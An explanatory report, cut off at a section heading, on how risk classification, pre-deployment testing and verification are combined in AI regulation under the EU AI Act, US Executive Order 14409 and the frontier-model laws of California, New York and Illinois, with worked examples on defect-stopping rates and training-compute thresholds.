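# How testing, verification and risk classification fit together in AI regulatory regimes

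## Testing, verification and risk classification: what each does and how they can be ordered

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly rely on three tasks. Risk classification assigns an AI system or model to a legal category that determines which duties apply. Pre-deployment testing measures what the system or model does, and how often it fails, before release or use. In verification, someone inside or outside the company checks that a claim is true or that a product meets a requirement. The European Union's AI Act, the US federal order of June 2026, the laws of California, New York and Illinois on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and the rules of China, South Korea and Vietnam all combine these tasks in some way. They differ in the order of the tasks, who does them, and what happens when they reveal a problem.

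Most of this law is new. The EU's Act entered into force in August 2024 and legislators amended it in July 2026. It applies in part now and will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Sorting by risk is much older. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers worried about over-regulation and wanted to spend scarce resources where they were most needed, leaving lower-risk firms with more freedom. Food safety and financial regulators also adopted it.

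Setting up institutions seems to be easier than testing or verification. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, rated the readiness of 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. The ratings use public information up to the end of August 2026, so a country would get little credit for a secret testing programme.

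### What goes in, what comes out, and who does it

Classification uses facts about a system or its maker to assign a category with duties attached. The EU Act looks mainly at what the system is for. Illinois looks at computing power and revenue, defining a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Legislators define the categories, but somebody else usually has to decide which one a product belongs in. In the EU, that is initially the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name.

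According to a list Fry takes from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, any risk-based regulator has to define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, categorise it, and tie the categories to institutions and resources. Testing cannot settle the first two, which are choices about whose interests count and how much. Without the last step, the categories have no practical effect.

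Testing needs a particular version of a system or model, a set of tasks or data to run it on, and a rule for scoring the results. It produces a measurement, such as an error rate or the share of simulated cyberattacks that a model completes. The developer, an outside laboratory or a government agency can run the tests.

Verification uses evidence, often including test results, to determine whether a requirement is met or a claim is true. Sometimes the company assesses itself, as providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do in the EU. In other cases, an outside body or a public authority makes the assessment.

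### Measuring and judging

People in the field use several related terms loosely, but an example can help distinguish them. Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. A laboratory runs it on 1,000 scans from stroke patients and finds that it misses the stroke in 60 of them. The laboratory has tested the software, but the result alone doesn't settle whether a hospital should have it.

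To judge a test result, someone has to compare it with a requirement. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives the EU definition of conformity assessment as a demonstration of whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. In the AI Act, the term refers to the procedure that providers of high-risk systems must complete before sale or use. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, states that the result can be negative. It also follows the international vocabulary in treating testing as one of the activities that make up conformity assessment, which is reasonable, since an assessor often needs tests. But a change in the law can alter the assessment without altering the test result. If legislators tighten the requirement,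 the software will still miss 60 strokes in 1,000, but it may no longer conform.

Another reason assessors look beyond test results is that nobody can test software exhaustively. According to CEN-CENELEC, under the older European directives on medical devices, notified bodies (organisations that an EU state designates to do third-party conformity assessments) expected makers of software devices to submit their full quality assurance system for review. Besides test results, the notified bodies wanted to know how the company developed its software and monitored it for problems after sale.

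Certification is an outside body's formal statement that something meets the requirements, usually on a dated certificate that states its scope. The stroke company can declare that its software conforms, but only an outside body can certify it. An audit examines an organisation's records, procedures and conduct against set criteria. An auditor could establish that the company ran the 1,000-scan test, and that a manager looked at the 60 misses, without opening a scan.

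In accreditation, a national accreditation body examines the assessor rather than the software, and attests that the assessor is competent to do a specific kind of assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, point out that a body accredited only to audit management systems lacks the competence to assess a technical system, and that an inspection body lacks the competence to assess a company's quality management. A buyer can therefore conclude little from an accredited assessor's approval without knowing what the assessor was accredited to do.

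### Three ways to order the work

In the EU, classification comes before testing and verification. A provider works out whether its system is high-risk and, if it is, must demonstrate conformity before placing it on the market.

The US federal *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) puts testing first and uses the results to decide a model's risk class. Agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

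Illinois lets developers release a model without waiting for an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must publish a summary of its own risk assessments by the time it deploys a new model and, from January 2028 at the earliest, hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance.

Classifying first is cheap. Regulators and companies can leave the great mass of harmless software alone and put their effort into a few categories. The weakness is that someone fixes the category before anyone has measured anything, and a dangerous system on the wrong side of the line never reaches the assessment at all. Testing first ties the category to what a model can actually do. But then somebody has to bring the model in for testing, and under the federal order that step is voluntary. The Illinois order costs developers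 no waiting time. An auditor who arrives in December, though, may be examining how a company handled a model that the public has used since January. (Some sorting happens first even there, because computing power and revenue decide who must hire an auditor, and the developer does its own risk assessment before release. It is the outside check that comes late.)

The EU borrowed its sequence for AI from product safety law, specifically the New Legislative Framework of 2008, a common template for European laws on goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. One half of the framework, Regulation 765/2008, formalised a system in which private assessors check products and a single national accreditation body in each country checks the assessors. The other half, Decision 768/2008, gave later laws definitions, duties and assessment procedures to copy. Based on the European Commission's early papers on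 AI, Jacobs and colleagues say the Commission chose this approach because a lot of AI would end up inside products that already needed an assessment, and it wanted to spare manufacturers a second one.

That was sensible, but most of these product laws predate the AI Act, and their drafters mostly did not have AI in mind when they decided which goods were dangerous enough to need an outside assessor. The AI Act reuses those decisions for AI components inside the goods, whether or not the AI has made the product riskier.

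### What a hand-off needs

Whatever the order, each stage is useful only if the next can use its result. Each hand-off between stages needs a defined result, someone to receive it, and a consequence.

The EU's written procedure for outside assessment of AI systems includes all of these. Under the early 2024 text of the Act, as reproduced by CEN-CENELEC, a notified body that finds a system does not conform must refuse the certificate and give the provider detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

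In Illinois, the auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the state of its internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the civil penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the attorney general enforces them. A damning audit therefore leads to a penalty only if the attorney general pursues it, with only a redacted copy to start from. Still, no other US state requires such an audit every year, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois when the governor signed the law in July.

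The federal hand-off is the hardest to judge from outside. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised the voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. The framework was still not public in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the questions outsiders could not answer. Crossing the threshold also has little consequence, at least on paper, because the order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing and a developer can decline to hand over its model.

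### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 1,000 AI systems each contain one dangerous defect, and that a regime stops a defect only if the system is in the regulated class, the test reveals the defect, and the assessor acts on it. Suppose also that the chances of these three steps are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which are made-up figures for illustration.

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

The regime stops 504 of the 1,000 defects, about half, although no single stage misses more than 30% of the defects that reach it. Of the 1,000, 200 are never tested because the system is outside the class. The tests miss 240 of the remaining 800. Assessors see the other 560 and let 56 through.

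The arithmetic also helps in deciding where to spend effort. A perfect assessor would raise the total from 504 to 560, perfect classification to 630, and a perfect test to 720. A government that responds to a scandal by getting tougher on assessors may be improving the stage that loses the fewest defects.

### When failures share a cause

The multiplication is exact as long as each rate describes the cases that got through the previous stage. The 0.9, for instance, must be the assessors' record on defects that a test had revealed in systems in the regulated class. In practice, a regulator is more likely to have rates from three separate exercises. Multiplying those gives the right answer only if the stages fail independently, and there are good reasons to think they don't.

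One reason is that an evasive company can weaken all three steps. It can describe its product's purpose narrowly to stay out of the regulated class and, if that fails, supply easy test data and then give the assessor thin documentation. Suppose half of the 1,000 defects are at candid companies, where the three rates are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, and half are at evasive ones, where they are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The averages are still 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, but the regime now stops 450 of the 500 defects at candid companies and only 120 of the 500 at evasive ones, or 570 in all. Multiplying the averages therefore underestimates the total and greatly overestimates how many defects are stopped at evasive companies, which most need watching.

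Shared causes of failure do more damage when one stage is meant to back up another. Suppose the original example had a second test that also caught 70% of defects. If its misses were unrelated to those of the first, the two tests together would catch 91%, and the regime would stop about 655 defects in 1,000. If both tests used the same data and missed the same defects, the second would add nothing and the total would stay at 504. The EU procedure includes a backup of this kind, because a notified body that is dissatisfied with the provider's tests must run its own. How much those tests add depends on how far the notified body's data and methods differ from the provider's.

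Sometimes the shared cause is in the law. Under one of the AI Act's two routes into the high-risk category, an AI component counts as high-risk only if product law already requires a third-party assessment of the product. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation exempts most custom-made devices from that assessment, including some in its higher risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues, analysing the Act as it stood before the July 2026 amendments, showed that this exemption also takes the AI inside such a device out of the high-risk category, so the Act's detailed requirements do not apply to it. Medical device law protects patients by other means, but the chance that the AI Act's own sequence stops a defect in one of these devices by this route is zero, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities would have suggested a half.

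The federal order may have the same problem at a different point, because the NSA's benchmark is the test and also determines the class. If the benchmark omits some way of attacking computers, a model that is good at it can escape designation, and the government may never get the 30 days of access in which its experts could have noticed. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside body in a position to catch errors. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as third-party assessors and leaving the final decision with the agencies. That would help against careless or self-serving judgements, but it would help less against a gap in the benchmark unless the research centres were free to run their own tests.

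## Classifying AI systems by intended use

The EU's AI Act classifies a system mainly by what its provider intends people to use it for, so the provider can work out the system's class before it has run. Under the US federal order, by contrast, a model's risk class depends on how it performs in a test. Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two routes into the high-risk category, one for AI in regulated products and one for a list of sensitive uses. Only the second has an exemption for systems with a limited role.

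A provider states the intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so it has some room to word them in a way that puts its product in a lower-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this. A company that markets a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, would be treated as intending those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's own examples promote them. Misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition, even when the provider could have foreseen it.

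### The order of the questions

A provider can treat the classification rules as a series of questions:

1. Does the system involve a practice that Article 5 prohibits? If so, the provider may not market it, and no conformity assessment can change that.
2. Is the system a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or such a product itself, and does the law require a third party to assess that product? If both are true, the system is high-risk.
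3. If not, does Annex III list the system's intended use? If it doesn't, the system is not high-risk.
4. If the use is listed, does the system have only a limited role, as Article 6(3) defines it? If not, it is high-risk.
5. Does the system profile people? If so, it is high-risk even if its role is limited.

The European Commission's overview of the Act lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Legislators added the ninth in July 2026, and it has applied since 2 December. It covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the law if the system is intended to produce such output, and also if its design makes that output "a reasonably foreseeable and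 reproducible outcome" and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Establishing that an outcome is reproducible seems to require running the system, so in this one case testing is part of deciding whether a system is prohibited.

### AI in regulated products

Annex I lists EU laws on the safety of products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and vehicles. An AI system inside one of these products is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

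The European Commission illustrates the second test with household gas appliances. An AI system that adjusts combustion to save energy does not serve a safety function, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide or a fire. A system that plans heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. Providers have more control over the first test, which depends on the purpose they define, than over the second, which depends on how the product is built and how it can fail.

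Legislators thought the original definition of a safety component was unclear and could cover too many systems. The 2026 regulation wrote the meaning of a safety function into the definition and added three paragraphs to Article 6. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control is now expressly not a safety component. Under the next paragraph, however, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one. The combustion optimiser therefore remains a safety component, and the change may be smaller than the industries that wanted it had hoped. The third paragraph covers products that need an outside assessor only because of other risks, such as radio interference. That requirement no longer makes their AI high-risk.

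The same regulation moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, alongside vehicles and aircraft. Article 6 still determines whether AI in a machine is high-risk, but most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to that AI. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### How the assessment route decides the class

Under the product route of the AI Act, an AI system's risk class depends on the assessment that product law already requires. This reverses the order one would expect, in which a regulator first decides how risky a product is and then chooses how strictly to assess it.

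EU law puts medical devices in classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk, according to factors such as their purpose and how invasive they are. The stroke-detection software in the earlier example would be in class III because doctors use its output for decisions that can lead to death or irreversible harm. A notified body must assess it, so it is also high-risk under the AI Act.

Suppose a manufacturer fits an electric wheelchair with cameras and an AI system that stops the chair before a flight of stairs. The system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. But an ordinary electric wheelchair is a class I device, and manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves. The second condition is therefore not met, and the AI system is not high-risk. The Act's detailed requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight don't apply to it, although a user could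 die if it missed the stairs. Medical device law still requires the chair to be safe.

Jacobs and colleagues accept that tying the AI's class to the product's class looks rational at first sight. But they object that a product safe enough for self-assessment may become more dangerous once unpredictable software controls part of it, and that Article 6 does not account for this. They find this surprising because critics had raised the problem in comments on the 2021 draft, and legislators conceded in one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) that machinery and medical devices containing AI might present risks that product law does not address. Jacobs and colleagues also want legislators to deal urgently with the exemption for custom-made medical devices. The July 2026 amendments to Article 6 did not add a fallback for such cases.

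The European Commission replies, in effect, that this is intentional. The Act is meant to build on a product's risk profile under product law, not change it, which spares makers of low-risk products an unnecessary burden. This reasoning holds as long as the product's class still reflects its danger after someone has added AI. The wheelchair's class probably doesn't, because it reflects the risks of a chair that its user steers and stops.

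Product law can itself correct the problem. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires a third-party assessment when machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function, and that requirement makes the AI high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues call this a workaround. The rule doesn't cover systems that stop learning before sale, and although medical device law contains similar arrangements, most of the other product laws don't.

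Some product laws, including those on toys, let the manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. Read literally, Article 6 of the AI Act would then exclude the toy's AI from the high-risk category, because the manufacturer is not required to use an outside assessor. Jacobs and colleagues rejected that reading. Another article of the Act allows manufacturers of products with high-risk AI to skip the assessor only if they also apply harmonised standards covering the Act's requirements. If skipping the assessor took the AI out of the high-risk category, that rule would never apply.

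Whether an AI system is classed as high-risk depends on whether the law would require an outside assessor if the manufacturer had applied no standards. The Commission's draft takes this view, and so do the amendments by the European Parliament and Council, which let manufacturers choose self-assessment where product law offers it but keep the AI in the high-risk class.

### Listed uses and limited roles

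Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, it gives an exhaustive list of uses, and a system is covered only if its use is listed. For example, the list includes software that scores individuals' creditworthiness, but the European Commission would exclude software that only examines companies' accounts.

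The Commission's 2021 proposal classified every system with a listed use as high-risk. *Guidance on Classification and Conformity Assessments for High-Risk AI Systems*, a guide to the early drafts, records that EU governments added an exception in December 2022 for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision. Under the more detailed exception in the final Act, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions.

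An AI system can qualify for exemption from high-risk classification under the EU AI Act by meeting any one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a human has already done, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It may also detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as long as it doesn't replace or influence the human assessment. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) says that providers should read these conditions narrowly.

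A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. Much of the software for schools, employers and welfare offices does this, so the rule probably excludes many of the systems whose providers would most like to use the exemption.

### A CV formatter and a CV ranker

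An employer might use one tool to put CVs into a standard template and another to score candidates against the job description and rank them. Neither tool is a regulated product, so their classification depends only on Annex III. It covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, and the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example.

The formatter arguably has a listed use too, since employers buy it for recruitment. But its provider can claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task, and the formatter does nothing else. It also does no profiling, because it doesn't evaluate anyone.

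The candidate-ranking tool can't qualify for an exemption from the high-risk class because its scores affect which candidates a manager looks at and it evaluates people using their personal data. A promise from the provider that a human will make every hiring decision would not change the class. Angene noted in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) that tools may be high-risk if they materially influence employment decisions, even when a human has the final say. The European Commission says a provider cannot turn a system into a low-risk one "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk class, so it would be odd if promising it exempted a system from that class.

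Most disputes will concern tools in between. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* suggests that a purely logistical, informational or retrospective tool is likely to be safe as long as it doesn't shape outcomes, but warns employers that the exemption offers limited relief. If the formatter also adds each candidate's years of relevant experience to the top of their CV, and the software decides which experience is relevant, it has begun to evaluate candidates. A formatter and a ranker sold as one package would count as a single system under the draft guidelines if their joint output materially influenced decisions about individuals, and the formatter would then lose its exemption. The same would apply to a chain of AI agents that each did a small part of the screening.

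The exemption depends on the formatter's task, and nobody has to measure how well it does it. If it dropped foreign qualifications from one CV in 20, some candidates would miss interviews. A provider that knew this would struggle to argue that the tool poses no significant risk, but the Act doesn't require the provider of an exempt system to run the test that would reveal the fault.

### Who decides, and what they must record

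The provider answers the classification questions first, and market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale, supervise the provider. Since the July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has instead supervised many of the systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An authority can later overrule a provider that has wrongly claimed the exemption.

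A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on sale or into use, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council kept the registration duty, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but removed from the form a short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of countries where it is available. An entry will still name the condition the provider relies on, but outsiders will have less information for checking the claim.

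This rule's duties to register and to write an assessment apply only to a provider that accepts that its system has a listed use. A provider that wants to avoid attention is therefore better off deciding that its intended use is not on the list. Under the draft guidelines, the sales materials must be read as a whole. This matters most in such cases, because the advertising may be the only evidence an authority has.

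Providers may also misclassify their systems in good faith. In ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance company A-LIGN predicts that most providers will make mistakes with Article 6(3). A-LIGN sells help with such problems, and his prediction does not measure how many systems are hard to classify.

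### The case for and against fixed lists

One objection is that lists go out of date. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By early 2023 the European Parliament was considering adding an "other applications" area to Annex III to cover ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2. Legislators eventually gave general-purpose models their own chapter, according to European Parliament Research.

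The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, and the Act provides for a yearly review of the list. The Parliament and the governments normally have three months to block an addition, or six if either asks for longer. Annex I is harder to change, because legislators have to amend product law. Article 6 lets a provider exempt an individual harmless system from a listed use, but it has no procedure for adding an individual dangerous system whose use is missing from the list.

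The other objection is that the provider first classifies its own system, and it has the most to gain from a lower-risk classification. High-risk status brings a conformity assessment, documentation and continuing duties, and no authority checks the provider's classification before sale.

Supporters of lists reply that they are predictable and cheap to apply. A provider can find out its system's class at the design stage, before paying for training data, and the class should be the same in every EU country. The provider also knows better than anyone what it is building. Measuring risk before classifying would be difficult for many of these uses. The harm a hiring tool does, for example, depends on the employer and the applicants as well as the software, and it is not obvious what a laboratory would test to measure it.

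This reply is persuasive for clear cases such as the CV ranker but weaker near the boundaries. Legislators conceded in 2026 that the old definition of a safety component did not let providers tell whether their systems qualified. The Commission's draft guidance on Annex III runs to well over 100 pages and will be expensive for a small company to apply. Predictability also doesn't stop a provider that understands the list from wording its sales materials to stay off it. This is a practical problem for the authorities, who get a register of the companies that claimed the exemption but not of those that decided they didn't need it.

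### The Commission's guidelines are still a draft

The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were due by 2 February 2026, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. It later extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reported. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The high-risk rules apply to listed uses from December 2027 and to products from August 2028.

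Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, still expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, and advises providers that depart from them to document their reasons. The draft also predates the final text of the July amendments. For example, it covers radio interference when explaining what counts as a safety component, whereas the amended Act covers it in the requirement for third-party assessment.

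## Classifying AI models by computing power or measured capability

Regulators can use a list of uses to classify a CV ranker because its provider can state what the software is for, which the developer of a general-purpose model can't do. The AI Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many other systems. One customer might use it to rank CVs, another to suggest recipes, and a third to get help breaking into a bank's network. Classifying the model by use would therefore put it in every class, including the unregulated one.

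*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) points out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on it inherits them, but that no single application reveals them. Inspecting a recipe app, for example, wouldn't show a regulator how well the underlying model can hack. The paper compares the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and finds that their prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Prohibitions on use can't be enforced until someone does harm.

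Regulators have used two measures in place of intended use to classify AI models. The EU and three US states use the amount of computation used to train a model. The US federal order relies on how well the model does in a test of hacking ability.

### Training compute in the EU and the states

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers have to budget for compute months ahead, so they know roughly what the total will be before they train the model. Classifying models by compute also doesn't require anyone to run a test or agree on what counts as dangerous.

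The EU classifies general-purpose models by capability and treats training compute only as evidence of it. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law.

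Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computation. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It then considers factors such as benchmark results, training data and the number of business users. From six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new reasons. Providers of models in the class have extra duties, mainly to test for severe risks and reduce them.

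California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) uses the same two thresholds as Illinois, and has neither the rebuttal nor the designation. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 used spending on compute instead of revenue, but amendments agreed with the governor brought its definitions close to California's, with the same figures. New York's law applies from January 2027. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) treats the three laws as variations on one approach based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

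The revenue test doesn't measure danger. It keeps the more expensive duties away from companies that might struggle to pay for them.

### A worked estimate

For most language models, a simple formula gives a rough figure for training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chips do per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

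For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The result is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36% of the threshold in the three states. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but its model wouldn't count as a frontier model under California law. The example is realistic, since Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of about this size released in 2024.

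The formula can also be used to estimate how much training data would bring a model of a given size to a threshold. A 400-billion-parameter model crosses the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and would need about 42 trillion to reach 10^26. A developer that plans to use 15 trillion therefore knows before training starts that its model will fall in the EU class. It is therefore reasonable for the EU's two-week period to begin when the provider learns that the model will cross the threshold, which may be well before it does. A developer whose estimate is close to a threshold would need a proper count, since the formula leaves out fine-tuning and much else.

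The tenfold gap between the thresholds can determine whether a country has any covered developers. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place them below the states' threshold of 10^26, based on published estimates. They found no developer based in any of their 20 jurisdictions that had reached it by the end of July 2026. For now, the states' definition seems to cover almost no companies other than American and perhaps Chinese ones.

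### What the count leaves out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If better methods halved the computation needed every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and after that the EU presumption would no longer cover it either. Some of the savings come from model design. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that used 40 billion at a time would need 3.6 × 10^24 operations for the same 15 trillion tokens. That is below the EU threshold and a tenth of the computation in the earlier example, although the model is more than twice as large.

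Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, and the small model can end up much more capable than one would expect from its own training compute. One of the AI Act's recitals closes part of the gap by counting fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward a model's total training compute, but it doesn't mention the computation someone else used to train the large model.

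A model can also perform better after training ends if its users let it reason for longer. The 400-billion-parameter model does about 800 billion operations for every token it writes. If it writes a million tokens to reach an answer instead of a thousand, it does a thousand times as much computation and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. Its training compute, and therefore its legal class, stays the same.

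The revenue test also has a gap, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* gives Safe Superintelligence as an example of a leading developer that has never released a model. A company like that could use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and still not be a "large" frontier developer in California, unless an affiliate had enough revenue.

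Compute thresholds can also include models that aren't very capable. A developer could spend 10^25 operations training on poor data and produce a mediocre model. A compute threshold would therefore be a poor basis for banning models, but such errors matter less if exceeding it only triggers a closer review. The EU can exempt a model above the threshold through rebuttal and include one below it through designation. California needs a new law to make either correction, although its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

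### What Executive Order 14409 measures

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a test and design a framework for using it, rather than setting a threshold for computing operations or revenue.

The classified benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not count as a "covered frontier model".

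Developers who join the voluntary framework give the government 30 days of access. They can ask whether a model under development meets the definition, and they can help choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The text in the Federal Register ties the 30 days to the partners' access, so the public may have to wait longer.

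The bar on mandatory licensing in section 3 also covers preclearance and permits. Under a later clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't rely on the order in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order itself did not define "covered frontier model." It said coverage could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

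### The framework that nobody has published

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was final. The next day, the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some others. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework and that the administration did not plan to publish it.

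Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, high-security facilities would hold the model, detailed logs would show who used it, and employees would have limited access. Officials from several agencies would review the model. They encouraged companies to send versions as close to release as possible.

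If this account is right, the framework has moved some way from the order. Whether a model is closed-source depends on how its developer distributes it, not on how well it can hack. The framework could therefore cover one model and exclude another with identical benchmark scores because the second model's developer planned to let people download it. As Nolan pointed out, it also excludes the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. Including them might have changed little, though. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. Excluding American developers of open models is a bigger problem, since they might well have volunteered, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded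 it.

It is unclear how much testing has happened under the framework. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency was talking to frontier companies, but he did not say whether any had handed over an unreleased model (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) alleged in a lawsuit that new models were already going through the review. Agencies had examined models informally before the framework existed. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6 and that Google gave the government early access to a cyber model.

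Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the White House's AI pre-release review framework. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) listed among the records a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed three exemptions for that document, including one for classified information. That fits poorly with *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), which reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the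 framework was not. Officials may have classified some of it later, or the early reporting may have been wrong.

### One agency on both sides of the test

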